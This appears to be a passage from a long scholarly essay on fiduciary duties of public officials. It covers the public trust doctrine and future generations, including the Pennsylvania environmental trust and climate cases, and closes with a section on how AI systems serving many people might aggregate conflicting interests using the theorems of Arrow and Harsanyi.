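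A fiduciary with several purposes has a harder choice. Under its statute, the Foundation must support two federal wildlife agencies, conserve American fish, wildlife and plants, and help foreign countries conserve theirs. If it has $1 million to spend on either a river in Montana or a marsh in Mexico, the statute does not rank the two. Miller and Gold accept that fiduciaries must balance such purposes, but think it would be odd to demand fairness between them, because fairness is owed to people. They suggest that a fiduciary should serve all the purposes honestly and not knowingly damage one by disregarding it or favouring a conflicting one.

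This standard leaves about as much discretion as *Edge* did, but gives the people who lose out less recourse. Under a family trust, a beneficiary whom the trustee never considered can go to court. The hungry pensioners can only hope that the attorney general takes up their case, and their interests matter only as far as they bear on the purpose. If the government's mandate had simply been to develop the West and support the tribes, the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe might have had no claim of its own to settle for $8 million. Miller and Gold leave room for such claims, because they accept that a legislature can also tell an agency to serve particular people.

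Their account works best for bodies with narrow tasks. It is much less helpful when a statute tells officials only to act in the public interest, because someone must then decide whose interests that includes. Enforcement is also harder at the top of government. An attorney general can sue a charity's trustee, and Congress can supervise a public corporation, but no higher official supervises the state as a whole.

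### Serving a community

Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, also denies that officials serve a class of beneficiaries, but he thinks they serve a community. A private trustee deals directly with her beneficiaries, whereas an official's main duty is to help make the community a good one, and her duties to individuals follow from that duty.

Endicott illustrates the difference with a rule of English trust law that lets beneficiaries end a trust and take the property if they are all adults and all agree. The husband and his grown-up children could share out the mother's £1 million, but the citizens of France, he observes, cannot dissolve the state and divide its property. No citizen owns a share of what the state owns, and a police chief who steals a patrol car steals from the police force, not from each resident of the town.

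Endicott thinks officials are fiduciaries for the bodies that employ them. A museum curator owes the museum a duty not to rent out its galleries for her own profit, much as a director owes such a duty to a company. The museum does not have to set its interests aside for its visitors, because its interest is the public interest. On this view, the rules against self-dealing are fiduciary, but they do not make the government a fiduciary for the people it governs.

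Public bodies' duties to individuals vary widely. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a flood board worked so carelessly that a farm stayed under water for six months, when competent work would have cleared it in a few days. The House of Lords held that the board had to avoid making the flood worse, but did not have to compensate the farmer for failing to help. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court reached a similar decision in a case where police had carelessly failed to protect a victim who telephoned for help.

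A trustee who was this careless with a beneficiary's property would normally have to pay compensation. Endicott defends the courts by arguing that a board that had to compensate everyone it failed to help might attempt less and do less good. The board exists to reduce flooding for the community, not to look after one farmer's land.

Some public duties are closer to a trustee's. An official with discretion to house people in need must use it for their benefit, and a prison must feed its inmates and protect them from fire and from one another. But the duty not to torture requires no special devotion to anyone, because an official can comply by leaving people alone. Endicott acknowledges that this mixture of duties does not by itself refute public fiduciary theory, since doctors and solicitors also owe some non-fiduciary duties to their patients and clients.

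### People the state must oppose

A man planning a murder is a harder case for the theory. Endicott thinks the police should be utterly hostile to his purposes. They should avoid killing him if they can, and must protect him from a lynch mob, but he is not a beneficiary of their efforts to stop him. At his trial, the jury must acquit him if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but it must not give any weight to his interest in being acquitted. The *Hodges* trustees breached their duty by ignoring some beneficiaries' interests in this way.

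Endicott anticipates the reply that the state is also a fiduciary for the potential victim, and can stop the murderer for her sake. The mother's trust suggests a stronger version of this reply, which is that a fiduciary need not take a beneficiary's side in everything. If one of the sons stole £50,000 from the fund, the trustee would have to try to recover it but would still be his trustee. This fits Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that loyalty to many people becomes a duty of fairness, since the state can justify a ban on murder even to a murderer. In *A Fiduciary Theory of Judging*, Leib, Ponet and Serota also treat the duty to hold a fair trial as fiduciary.

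The reply is persuasive, but it makes the theory much less distinctive. If the state can imprison a beneficiary for life and ignore his interest in going free, then calling him a beneficiary means little more than that the state must treat him fairly, which hardly anyone would deny. Endicott thinks the greatest risk for public fiduciary theorists is that it will become impossible to disagree with them.

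### How a community settles a conflict

The community view also has a problem with conflicting interests. Endicott defines the public good as anything that makes for a good community and that officials can rightly and effectively secure. In one of his examples, the bridges over the Firth of Forth in Scotland were a public good if the authorities had good reason to spend the money on them. Otherwise, the authorities should have spent it on something else and let people cross the river upstream at Stirling.

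The authorities cannot decide from this definition alone whether to build the bridge. Endicott does not expect a complete theory of the public good, because the public good depends so much on circumstances. When people disagree, he says, the community needs a coordinated way of deciding, and having one is itself part of the public good. Parliament might therefore choose the bridge, and someone who wanted a hospital would have to accept that Parliament had decided for the whole community.

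That is realistic, but it can be hard on whoever loses. The farmer in *East Suffolk* was told, in effect, to put up with six months of floodwater so that the board could serve everyone better. Endicott limits such sacrifices by making justice part of the public good, so officials may not pursue a good end by unjust means. He also says it must be good for the community to exist as a community. This condition matters for the Paiutes, who were a community of their own. Saying that irrigating the desert served the public good assumes that they and the farmers belonged to the same public.

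### People who disagree

Jackson, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, starts from the fact that citizens disagree about what is good for them. She argues that private fiduciary law works because a specific person gives the instructions or a court can identify the beneficiaries' interests. A judge can read the mother's will and find out who her children are, but the public has left no such document, and its members want incompatible things.

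Seth Davis had raised this objection in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), on which Jackson draws. He argued that public officials lack a determinate beneficiary because people disagree about whom an official serves and what would be good for those served.

Colonial assemblies in North America tried to treat citizens as principals who could each instruct an agent. In seventeenth-century Maryland, a freeman could appoint a member of the assembly as his proxy. Freemen kept withdrawing their proxies, giving them to someone else or turning up to vote in person. Counting the votes became nearly impossible, and the colonies had given up the system by the end of the century.

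Jackson fears that if nobody can identify the public's interest, a duty to serve it will help whoever claims to know what it is. This may be a judge who overrules elected officials, or a demagogue who says that he alone speaks for the people and that his opponents are traitors.

She illustrates the first danger with an elected prosecutor whose office has long concentrated on property crimes committed by members of racial minorities and neglected white-collar crime, often committed by white businessmen. The prosecutor campaigns on a promise to change this, wins, and spends her term on white-collar cases because she believes impartiality requires her to correct the imbalance. A court enforcing a fiduciary duty of impartiality might disagree and stop her, replacing her idea of impartiality, which the voters had endorsed, with its own.

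The example shows that impartiality has more than one reasonable meaning, but a fiduciary duty need not lead to this result. A court that followed *Edge* would ask whether the prosecutor had used her power for its proper purpose and considered the relevant factors, and she would probably pass. The danger is that judges will go further and decide for themselves what is fair.

English judges have sometimes enforced fiduciary duties against elected authorities. They struck down free travel for pensioners and, in a decision reported in 1983, a cut in London's public transport fares. In both cases they protected the people who funded the service from an authority that wanted to help passengers. Jackson concedes that American courts seem to have enforced trustees' duties against officials only in clear cases of corruption, so the threat is more distant there.

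Jackson reports several replies from public fiduciary theorists. In *Fiduciary Administration* (2010), Criddle argues that the people have an objective public interest, even though they have no single will. His claim is plausible for clean water or an honest police force, but it does not settle who should pay for buses.

A better reply is that a fiduciary duty need not involve judges. In *Fiduciary Representation and Deliberative Engagement with Children* (2012), Leib and Ponet argue that representatives must actively find out what their constituents need, and that courts need not, and perhaps should not, enforce this duty. Galoob and Leib's *The Core of Fiduciary Political Theory* (2019) likewise focuses on the design of political institutions.

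Jackson worries that judges will be tempted to enforce anything that looks like a legal standard. That is a reason to word the duty carefully, but it does not show that officials have no duty. The larger problem for the theorists is that an official can fulfill a duty to consult the pensioners and the taxpayers and still not know what to do when they disagree.

### Elections and deference

Jackson thinks company law is a better model for government than the law of trusts or agency, because shareholders, like members of the public, disagree with each other. Day traders care about short-term changes in the share price, most ordinary investors care about long-term growth, and short sellers profit if the price falls. Delaware's courts say that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its shareholders", but they largely let directors decide what is good for the company. Under the business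 judgment rule, they will not usually question a board's decision to favour long-term investors over short-term ones. Shareholders who dislike the decision can vote for new directors or sell their shares.

Courts are much stricter about protecting the vote. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), a Delaware court held that a board needs a "compelling justification" for impeding a shareholder vote. Shareholders can also demand company records if they have a proper purpose. Jackson wants judges to treat government similarly, leaving policy to elected officials and vigorously protecting people's power to remove them. The prosecutor would have to defend her priorities at the next election rather than in court.

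She thinks the two cases differ because a state has more power than a company and its citizens cannot leave as easily as shareholders can sell their shares. She concludes that everyone should have a vote and that basic liberties need lasting protection from majorities. But she thinks courts should defer to politicians on policy even more than to directors, because the public's interest is harder to determine than a company's.

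Even when everyone has a vote, a majority can outvote the same minority every time. Basic liberties protect the minority if the majority tries to close its newspapers, but they help less if the majority keeps cutting its bus services.

Protecting the vote may also require judges to make the kind of decision that Jackson wants to keep from them. In another of her examples, a legislator redraws electoral boundaries to correct racial gerrymandering, and a court finds the legislator disloyal because she might benefit from the new map. But a court that guarded political votes as closely as Delaware's courts guard shareholders' votes would have to examine that map. On this point, company law supports Rave's proposal for strict review of redistricting better than it supports deference.

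### What each view means for the pensioners

The table compares the four views and applies each to the free bus travel.

| What the public is | Whom or what officials serve | How they settle conflicts | Who enforces the duty | Free bus travel for pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of beneficiaries | Everyone subject to the state's power | They treat each group fairly and give reasons that they could offer to the losers | Courts and other independent bodies | Allowed if the council can justify it to taxpayers |
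| A purpose | The purpose that a founder or legislature has set | They interpret the purpose and judge how best to achieve it | Attorneys general and other supervisors | Allowed if it serves the purpose for which the council runs buses |
| A single community | The good of the community | They use its political institutions, within the limits of justice | Mainly political institutions, with courts enforcing particular legal duties | Allowed if it is a just way to improve the community |
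| People who disagree | Citizens, who define their own interests through politics | Elected officials decide and voters judge them | Voters, with courts protecting the vote and basic liberties | Allowed unless a law forbids it, and voters can reverse it |

The best description may depend on the official's job. A transport authority with a narrow statute serves a purpose, a housing officer's applicants are close to being her beneficiaries, and a council setting its whole budget is deciding for a community whose members disagree. None of the four views ranks pensioners above taxpayers, but the choice between them affects what a pensioner can do if the council later withdraws her free travel. She could ask a court to make the council justify its decision if she counts as a beneficiary, but would probably have to wait for the next election if she counts only as a voter.

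## Future generations as beneficiaries, 1970 to 2025

People alive now will decide how much forest and clean water people born in 2100 inherit and what climate they live in. Those future people cannot vote on these decisions, whereas a pensioner who loses her free bus travel can vote against the council. Trust law already protected a family's unborn grandchildren, and from 1970 lawyers tried to extend this protection to whole populations.

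### Sax and Brown Weiss

Under the public trust doctrine, government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public. Quirke (2016), in *The Public Trust Doctrine*, traces it to sixth-century Roman law, which treated the air, running water and the sea as common property. In the leading American case, *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that the state legislature could not grant a large part of Chicago's harbour to a private company. The Court reasoned that every legislature has the same power as the one before. A legislature that gave away the harbour would have taken the decision from later legislatures and the people who elected them.

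The public trust doctrine had mostly concerned waterways until the law professor Joseph Sax applied it more widely in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970). Citizens had begun suing the agencies meant to protect the public interest over highways, offshore oil leases and the loss of parkland, and Sax offered them a legal theory. According to *Joseph Sax and the Idea of the Public Trust* (Rose, 2003), Sax was increasingly worried that small interest groups had too much influence over government. A developer who fills in a marsh may make millions, while each of the many people living nearby loses very little, so the developer lobbies harder. Future people are in a worse position than those residents because they cannot lobby at all.

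In *The Planetary Trust*, Edith Brown Weiss (1984) applied the idea to the whole planet, describing each generation as both a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary of the same trust. Unlike the mother's trustee, who may not buy the family house for herself, a living generation has to use the water and soil it holds for others, so self-dealing is hard to avoid.

Brown Weiss's *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) sets out three principles governing how much a generation may use. The first, conservation of options, requires each generation to preserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later generations can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. The second, conservation of quality, requires each generation to pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. The third, conservation of access, gives everyone alive a fair right to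 use what earlier generations left and requires them to keep that access open for their successors.

The third principle matters because the living also have conflicting interests. A ban on clearing a forest may help people in 2100 but harm a poor farmer who needs the land now. Brown Weiss thought the farmer had a claim too, but the principles do not determine how much forest he may clear.

### People who would not otherwise exist

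In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for the claim that the living can harm future people. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy therefore affects who is born, because it changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit imagined a community that chooses to use up its resources instead of conserving them. After a century or two, the population would be entirely different from the one that conservation would have produced. Its members might have hard lives, but if those lives were worth living, they could not complain that the policy had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

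Parfit still thought the policy was wrong, but he argued that its wrongness could not consist in harm to particular people. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Brown Weiss replied that the rights belong to generations as groups, so it does not matter who their members are or how many there are. A generation that inherits poisoned rivers has received less than its share, whoever is in it. This avoids the problem but raises another, since it is hard to see how anyone can wrong a group without wronging any of its members.

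The mother's trust suggests a better reply. Suppose her trustee squanders half the fund, so her daughter has to take a job in another city, where she meets the father of her son. The son would not exist without the trustee's breach. He could presumably still claim as one of the grandchildren, because a court would compare the fund with what it should have been, not his life with never having been born. However, he has a share only because his grandmother's will gave him one, and no will gives future people a share of the planet. The example shows that the non-identity problem does not defeat future people's claim if they are entitled to something, but it does not show that they are entitled to anything.

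### Tobin's rule

In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the economist James Tobin worked out how much the living may spend if they must treat later generations as equals. He called the trustees of a university "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He argued that they should assume the university will last for ever and spend only what its endowment can keep providing.

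If a $100 million endowment earns 7 per cent a year and prices rise by 3 per cent, Tobin's rule lets the trustees spend about $4 million in the first year, the same as a 4 per cent unitrust would pay, and the fund still keeps up with inflation. If they spent 6 per cent a year instead, today's students would get 50 per cent more. But after about twenty-one years students would get less than under Tobin's rule, and after fifty years the fund would have lost more than 60 per cent of its purchasing power.

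The rule works because money can earn a return. A gas field earns no return, and once one generation burns the gas, later generations cannot use it. A state can treat generations alike only by leaving the gas in the ground or by selling it and putting the money into something that lasts. In 1802, Lord Eldon required trustees to sell an annuity and reinvest the money in this way.

### Discounting

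A government deciding whether to prevent a distant disaster has to compare costs now with benefits much later. Economists usually do this by discounting, which means dividing the future sum by (1 + r)^t, as in the *Chesterfield* formula. The table shows the present value of a future loss of 1 million.

| Discount rate | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 100 years | Loss in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 820,000 | about 370,000 | about 137,000 |
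| 3% | about 554,000 | about 52,000 | about 2,700 |
| 5% | about 377,000 | about 7,600 | about 58 |

For a harm a century away, the choice between 1 and 5 per cent changes the answer almost fiftyfold. Economists often build the yearly rate, r, from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Their product, ηg, is a reason for discounting money, because an extra pound will do less for people in 2125 if they are much richer than people today. Someone can accept this and still think everyone's welfare matters equally.

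The other term, δ, discounts welfare itself, giving a person's suffering less weight just because it happens later. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, which gave a total rate of about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, a loss of 1 million in a century counts as about 249,000 today. William Nordhaus, an American economist who criticised the review, preferred values close to 1.5 per cent for δ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for g. These give a rate of 5.5 per cent, at which the same loss counts as about 4,700. With Stern's δ and Nordhaus's other values, it would count as about 18,000. Much of their disagreement was therefore about growth and inequality rather than whether later lives matter less.

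The main argument against discounting future welfare is that a person's date of birth is no better a reason for giving her pain less weight than her place of birth. Ramsey thought the practice indefensible in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. Discounting also has extreme results over long periods. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. A trustee who reasoned like this would breach her duty of impartiality, since she could not justify giving a husband capital held for the children on the ground that he was born first.

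One argument for discounting the welfare of future people is that they may never exist, because a catastrophe could end humanity first. Stern chose a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this reason. The argument rests on the probability of extinction, and it supports only a very low rate.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should reflect the returns people accept when they save and invest, because economists have no authority to replace the public's preferences with their own ethics. But future generations cannot yet save or invest, so those returns do not reflect their preferences.

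A more serious argument is that a zero discount rate would require too much sacrifice from the living. If there will be endless future generations, it would seem worth giving up £100 to produce £1 a year for ever, however poor the people giving it up, and then worth giving up another £100. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1999 that people may reasonably give more weight to themselves and those close to them. This justifies a limit on what the living must give up, which is different from treating later suffering as less bad.

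Arrow's argument has some force in Brown Weiss's trust, because the living are beneficiaries as well as trustees. It would not help an ordinary trustee, who is not allowed to favor herself at all.

### Pennsylvania's constitutional trust

Pennsylvania wrote a trust for future generations into its constitution after earlier generations had left it with extensive environmental damage to repair. Justice Donohue reprints the history in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth* (2017). By 1920 loggers had stripped much of the state of its trees and moved on. Coal companies left behind more than 250,000 acres of abandoned surface mines and about 2,400 miles of polluted streams, and the state later estimated that reclaiming the mines would cost $15 billion.

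On 18 May 1971, Pennsylvania voters approved article I, section 27 of the state constitution by 1,021,342 to 259,979. Its first sentence gives the people a right to clean air, pure water and the preservation of the environment's natural, scenic, historic and aesthetic values. The second makes public natural resources "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come". The third makes the state trustee of these resources and requires it to "conserve and maintain" them for everyone's benefit.

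For forty years section 27 had little effect in court. In *Payne v. Kassab* (1973), a lower court devised a test that a project passed if it complied with existing statutes, its backers had made a reasonable effort to limit the damage, and the harm did not clearly outweigh the benefits. A project that obeyed the legislature's rules would nearly always pass, so section 27 hardly restrained the legislature.

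That changed with *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). During a boom in shale gas, the legislature had passed Act 13 of 2012, which required towns to allow drilling in every zoning district, including residential ones, and stopped them from setting stricter local rules. The state's Supreme Court struck down these provisions. *The potential meanings of a constitutional public trust* (Dernbach, 2015) calls this the first time a Pennsylvania court had used section 27 to hold legislation unconstitutional. But only three justices relied on section 27. The fourth justice in the majority relied on due process, as *Thinking anew about the environmental rights amendment* (2022) explains, so the trust reasoning did not yet bind other courts.

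Chief Justice Castille, who wrote for the three, found two duties of impartiality in section 27. The state had to deal fairly with everyone alive and balance the interests of the living against those of the unborn. Act 13 failed the first duty because some communities would have carried much heavier burdens than others, with no power to reduce them. On the second, Castille warned that politicians with short terms of office tend to favour present consumption, and said the state should try to compensate for this. He accepted that development might use up some of the state's resources, and did not think section 27 required the state to freeze them as they were.

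### The royalties

The next dispute was about money from gas under state forests. A 1955 statute had reserved this money for conservation, recreation, dams and flood control. Starting in 2009, the legislature moved much of it into the general budget, and the Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation sued. The lower court allowed the transfers, reasoning that the general budget also benefits the people.

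In 2017, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected both this reasoning and the *Payne* test. Four of the six participating justices held that section 27 creates a real trust, and that courts should interpret it using the private trust law in force when voters adopted the section. Unlike a landowner, who can spend the money from selling gas as he likes, a trustee who sells trust property must keep the proceeds in the same trust. Royalties are payment for the gas, so they were trust capital, and the state could spend them only on conserving and maintaining natural resources.

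The state argued that the words "for the benefit of all the people" allowed any spending that helped the public. The majority replied that a trustee may use trust property only for the trust's purposes, even if some other use would help the beneficiaries. The majority struck down two provisions on royalties and said that money transferred to the general budget would probably need an accounting.

Drilling companies also paid rent and made large payments when they signed the leases. These were harder to classify, because rent is normally income and the trust still has the land when the lease ends. The justices sent this question back to the lower court.

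### Dividing income between the living and the unborn

When the lower court reconsidered the case in 2019, it applied the rules that govern a family trust, treating living Pennsylvanians as life tenants and future generations as remaindermen. It then used old statutes on principal and income and a doctrine about wells to conclude that the legislature could spend at least part of the gas lease money on schools for current residents.

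In July 2021 the Supreme Court reversed this decision. The majority held that section 27 made living and future citizens "simultaneous beneficiaries" with equal interests and gave nobody a right to income. All the money therefore had to go back into the trust. The website of the American College of Environmental Lawyers described the decision as important for fairness between generations.

Chief Justice Baer dissented in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2021). A private trust usually has a long document that names its beneficiaries and says what each will receive, but this trust rests on two sentences. He doubted that voters in 1971 had thought about successive or simultaneous beneficiaries, or had meant to deal with income at all. He accepted general duties of prudence, loyalty and impartiality, but not the detailed private rules, which he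 said would leave officials unsure which parts of trust law a court might apply next. He also saw no self-dealing, because the general budget pays for roads, schools and health services. Saylor also dissented, and had earlier found it incongruous to use private trust law here.

Baer described a method that Dernbach had proposed for such cases. A court would first identify the public trust's terms and purpose and ask whether they answer the question. If they do not, it would look for helpful principles of trust law and choose those that best carry out the purpose. Baer considered the method thoughtful but too demanding for the agencies that would have to predict the result.

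The majority was right that the family model does not fit. The mother's children eventually receive her £1 million outright, and the trust ends, but no generation of Pennsylvanians will ever receive the forests outright. People born in 2050 will use them and pass them on, just as people do now, so every generation resembles a life tenant rather than a remainderman.

But "simultaneous" is not quite accurate either, because the living can use up the water before someone born in 2150 has a chance to use it. The rules on income and capital were designed for that conflict, and their idea still applies to renewable resources. The living can catch the fish that the river replaces each year and leave the stock intact. Gas is not renewable, so the nearest equivalent would be to invest the proceeds and spend only the return, as Tobin recommended. On $100 million of royalties with a real return of 4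 per cent, that would give every generation about $4 million a year in today's money.

The Pennsylvania court did not require this. It restricted what the state may buy with the money, but not when the state may spend it. The state could spend all $100 million this year. Planting forests would mostly benefit people not yet born, while repairing picnic sites would mostly benefit the living. Baer could also have objected that a good school might do more for people in 2060 than a new car park in a state forest. But his own reading has a worse problem, because a state that could sell the resources and spend the proceeds on anything would eventually have nothing left to conserve.

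Later events illustrate the weakness of a rule about purposes. According to *PA Supreme Court*, a post on Dernbach's website, the legislature began using much of the money for the daily expenses of the department that runs the state's parks and forests. The Foundation sued again, and in 2022 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court required an accounting but upheld the spending provisions on their face. A separate opinion in *PA Enviro Defense Fdn, Aplt. v. Commonwealth* argued that the provisions were incompatible with the two earlier decisions. If the legislature gives the department $60 million of trust money and withdraws $60 million of tax funding, the general budget gains $60 million and spending on forests does not increase.

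### Climate cases based on rights

Most of the successful climate cases since then have relied on rights instead of trusts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the fullest account of fairness over time in *Neubauer v. Germany* (March 2021). A 2019 statute required Germany to cut its emissions by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, but included too little detail about what would happen afterwards. The court used an expert estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its part in limiting warming. The emissions the statute permitted would have used up all but about 1 billion tonnes of that by 2030.

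People who are young now would then have had to cut emissions drastically in a very short time, and the state would probably have had to restrict much of what they do, since almost everything people do still causes emissions. The court held that the statute already threatened their future freedom. It ordered the legislature to set out how emissions would be reduced after 2030, and the legislature responded with targets of a 65 per cent reduction by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045.

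The German court's reasoning resembles the old objection to letting a life tenant take every payment from an annuity. A carbon budget is also a wasting asset, and the court objected to one generation using nearly all of it. But it did not treat the state as a trustee. The claimants won on their own constitutional rights, as living people who would still be there after 2030. Article 20a of the German constitution separately obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but gives individuals no right to sue. The court read this duty together with the claimants' rights, so it helped determine what the state could justify to people already alive.

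In *Held v. Montana* (December 2024), sixteen young people challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power stations. Montana's constitution guarantees a right to a clean and healthful environment. The state's Supreme Court held six to one that this right includes a stable climate, and struck down the law. The constitution also requires the state to maintain the environment "for present and future generations", but the young people won as holders of a right, not as beneficiaries of a trust.

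In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in Oregon in 2015, twenty-one young people sued the federal government, claiming a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life and a federal public trust over the atmosphere. In 2020 an appeals court accepted much of their evidence but dismissed the case by two votes to one, because the majority thought a court had no power to order and supervise a national plan for phasing out fossil fuels. The claimants asked for less in an amended complaint, but the same appeals court ordered its dismissal in May 2024, and the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2025. No court finally decided whether the federal government holds the atmosphere in trust.

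The scope of the remedy explains these results at least as well as whether the claim rested on a trust or on rights. The Montana court only had to strike down one statute, the German court told the legislature to finish its own plan, and the Pennsylvania court limited how the state could spend its money. The *Juliana* claimants originally wanted a judge to oversee national energy policy, and would probably have lost even with a better theory of the public trust.

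The International Court of Justice took a third approach in its unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' climate duties, and did not make states trustees for the unborn. It advised that treaties and customary law require states to use stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may have to stop the conduct and make reparation. States owe these duties mainly to one another. The Court also recognised a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as necessary for the enjoyment of other human rights. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, but national courts can rely on its reasoning.

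### Who acts for people not yet born

Unborn beneficiaries cannot sue, vote or agree to a settlement, and by the time they exist it will often be too late to compensate them. Georgina Nestle could not prove what 64 years of poor investment had cost her, even though her trustee was a single bank with written records. Someone in 2150 who wanted compensation for an extinct fish species or a flooded city would have to sue people long dead. Someone else therefore has to obtain any effective remedy before the harm occurs.

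Future generations are usually represented by a living claimant whose interests happen to coincide with theirs. The young people in *Neubauer* could speak for people living in 2050 because they expected to be alive then, but nobody alive has the same personal stake in 2250. The Supreme Court of the Philippines went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), when it let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of unborn generations as well as themselves. This allows a case to begin, but it does not ensure that the children want what later generations would want, or that they would refuse a settlement that suited only the living.

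In a family case like *Gilmore*, a court can appoint a guardian for beneficiaries who cannot speak for themselves, and some countries have created similar offices for their future generations. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and later abolished it. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner in 2008 but turned the post into a deputy ombudsman position in 2012. A 2015 statute in Wales created a commissioner who can review and advise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions. These officials depend on legislatures elected by the people whose conduct they are supposed to question, whereas the guardian in *Gilmore* answered to a judge.

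The interests of later generations will also conflict with each other. A sea wall that lasts eighty years would help people in 2080, while the same money spent on cutting emissions might do more for people in 2200. A guardian acting for both groups would face the same choice as the Kentucky bank with its two trusts, and neither group could tell her what it preferred.

In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), Brown Weiss warned that her planetary trust was in danger because countries were focusing on short-term problems and national action. A constitution offers better protection than a commissioner or an ordinary statute because it is harder to change and courts can enforce it against the legislature. But an amendment needs only the approval of two successive sessions of Pennsylvania's legislature and a majority of those who vote, so living Pennsylvanians could repeal section 27 the same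 way they adopted it.

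## AI systems acting for many people at once, 2017 to 2026

Anyone who designs an AI system to act for many people has to decide how much weight to give each person's interests, just as a guardian for people living in 2080 and 2200 would. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks, such as booking travel, with little supervision. Most work for one user at a time, but a team can share an agent that runs its calendar, a hospital could use one to allocate appointments, and some companies' charters name all of humanity as the beneficiary.

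An AI system instructed to serve everyone also needs a rule for what to do when people want different things. Such a rule performs aggregation, combining many people's interests or preferences into one ranking of options. Developers may adopt one without noticing, because they train language models partly on people's ratings of possible answers, and the training method has to combine those ratings when the raters disagree.

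### Two impartial rules with different answers

Suppose a system must choose between options A and B for three people, and the scores measure how well each person would do. The last two rows show the same options after a designer has measured the third person on a scale that makes that person's scores ten times as high.

| Option | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Lowest score |
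|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| A, third person rescaled | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B, third person rescaled | 6 | 6 | 60 | 72 | 6 |

On the original scores, a rule that maximises the total selects A, and a rule that protects the worst-off person selects B. Both rules are impartial because neither depends on who the three people are, so swapping the first and third people would not change either result. Both options are Pareto-optimal, since moving from A to B harms two people and moving from B to A harms the third.

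Without a will that ranks the beneficiaries' interests, the designer has to choose both the rule and the scale. Scoring the third person on a scale ten times larger reverses both answers, even though the outcomes for each person are the same. Multiplying the three scores instead of adding them avoids this problem, because B wins by 216 to 100 on the first scale and by 2,160 to 1,000 on the second. But the product depends on where zero is set. If everyone's original scores were ten points higher, A would win by 4,400 to 4,096.

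### Arrow's theorem

A designer could try to avoid comparing scores by asking people only to rank the options. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would combine two or more people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group.

Arrow thought a reasonable rule should work whatever rankings people held. If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it should also rank X above Z. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. The group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of Z. No one person's preferences should always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions.

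Majority voting is one rule that can fail. Suppose a system manages a village's budget and three residents each rank a clinic, a school and a bridge.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | School | Bridge |
| Ben | School | Bridge | Clinic |
| Cara | Bridge | Clinic | School |

Two of the three prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the bridge, and two prefer the bridge to the clinic, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the system puts the clinic against the school first and the winner against the bridge, the village gets a bridge. If it starts with the school and the bridge, the village gets a clinic, so whoever programmed the order of the votes has decided the result.

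Group decisions can still be fair despite Arrow's result. Majority voting works well when there are only two options. It also avoids circles when the options lie along a line, such as budgets of £1 million, £2 million and £3 million, and each person prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. Rankings also leave out how much better one option is for a person than another. The third person in the first table would rank B above A even if B were only slightly better for her. A system that considers how much people gain or lose can avoid Arrow's result, but it must compare one person's gain with another's loss.

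### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about rules that do use this information. He assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles, so that numbers called utilities can represent their preferences. A person with a utility of 10 for one outcome and 0 for another would value an even chance of either at 5. He also assumed that the group's choices among gambles are consistent in the same way, that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

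W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is its weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights, the original scores favour A. If the third person's weight is more than 1.6 times each of the others', the scores favour B. A designer who wants equal weights still has to justify the scale chosen for each person's utility.

The theorem does exclude the rule that protects whoever ends up worst off. Suppose two people can either have 4 each for certain or toss a coin, where the winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. Each would get 5 on average from the toss, so both prefer it. A system that protected the eventual loser would refuse the toss, against the wishes of both. A defender of the rule could answer that one of them will end up with nothing, even though both preferred the toss beforehand.

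The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group need not treat gambles the way a single person does. If two patients are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first patient. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both methods the same score, because the total benefit is the same. The objection is persuasive when people value a fair chance in itself. By this reasoning, a trustee with one indivisible heirloom and two equally deserving children could toss a coin.

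### When the principals disagree about the facts

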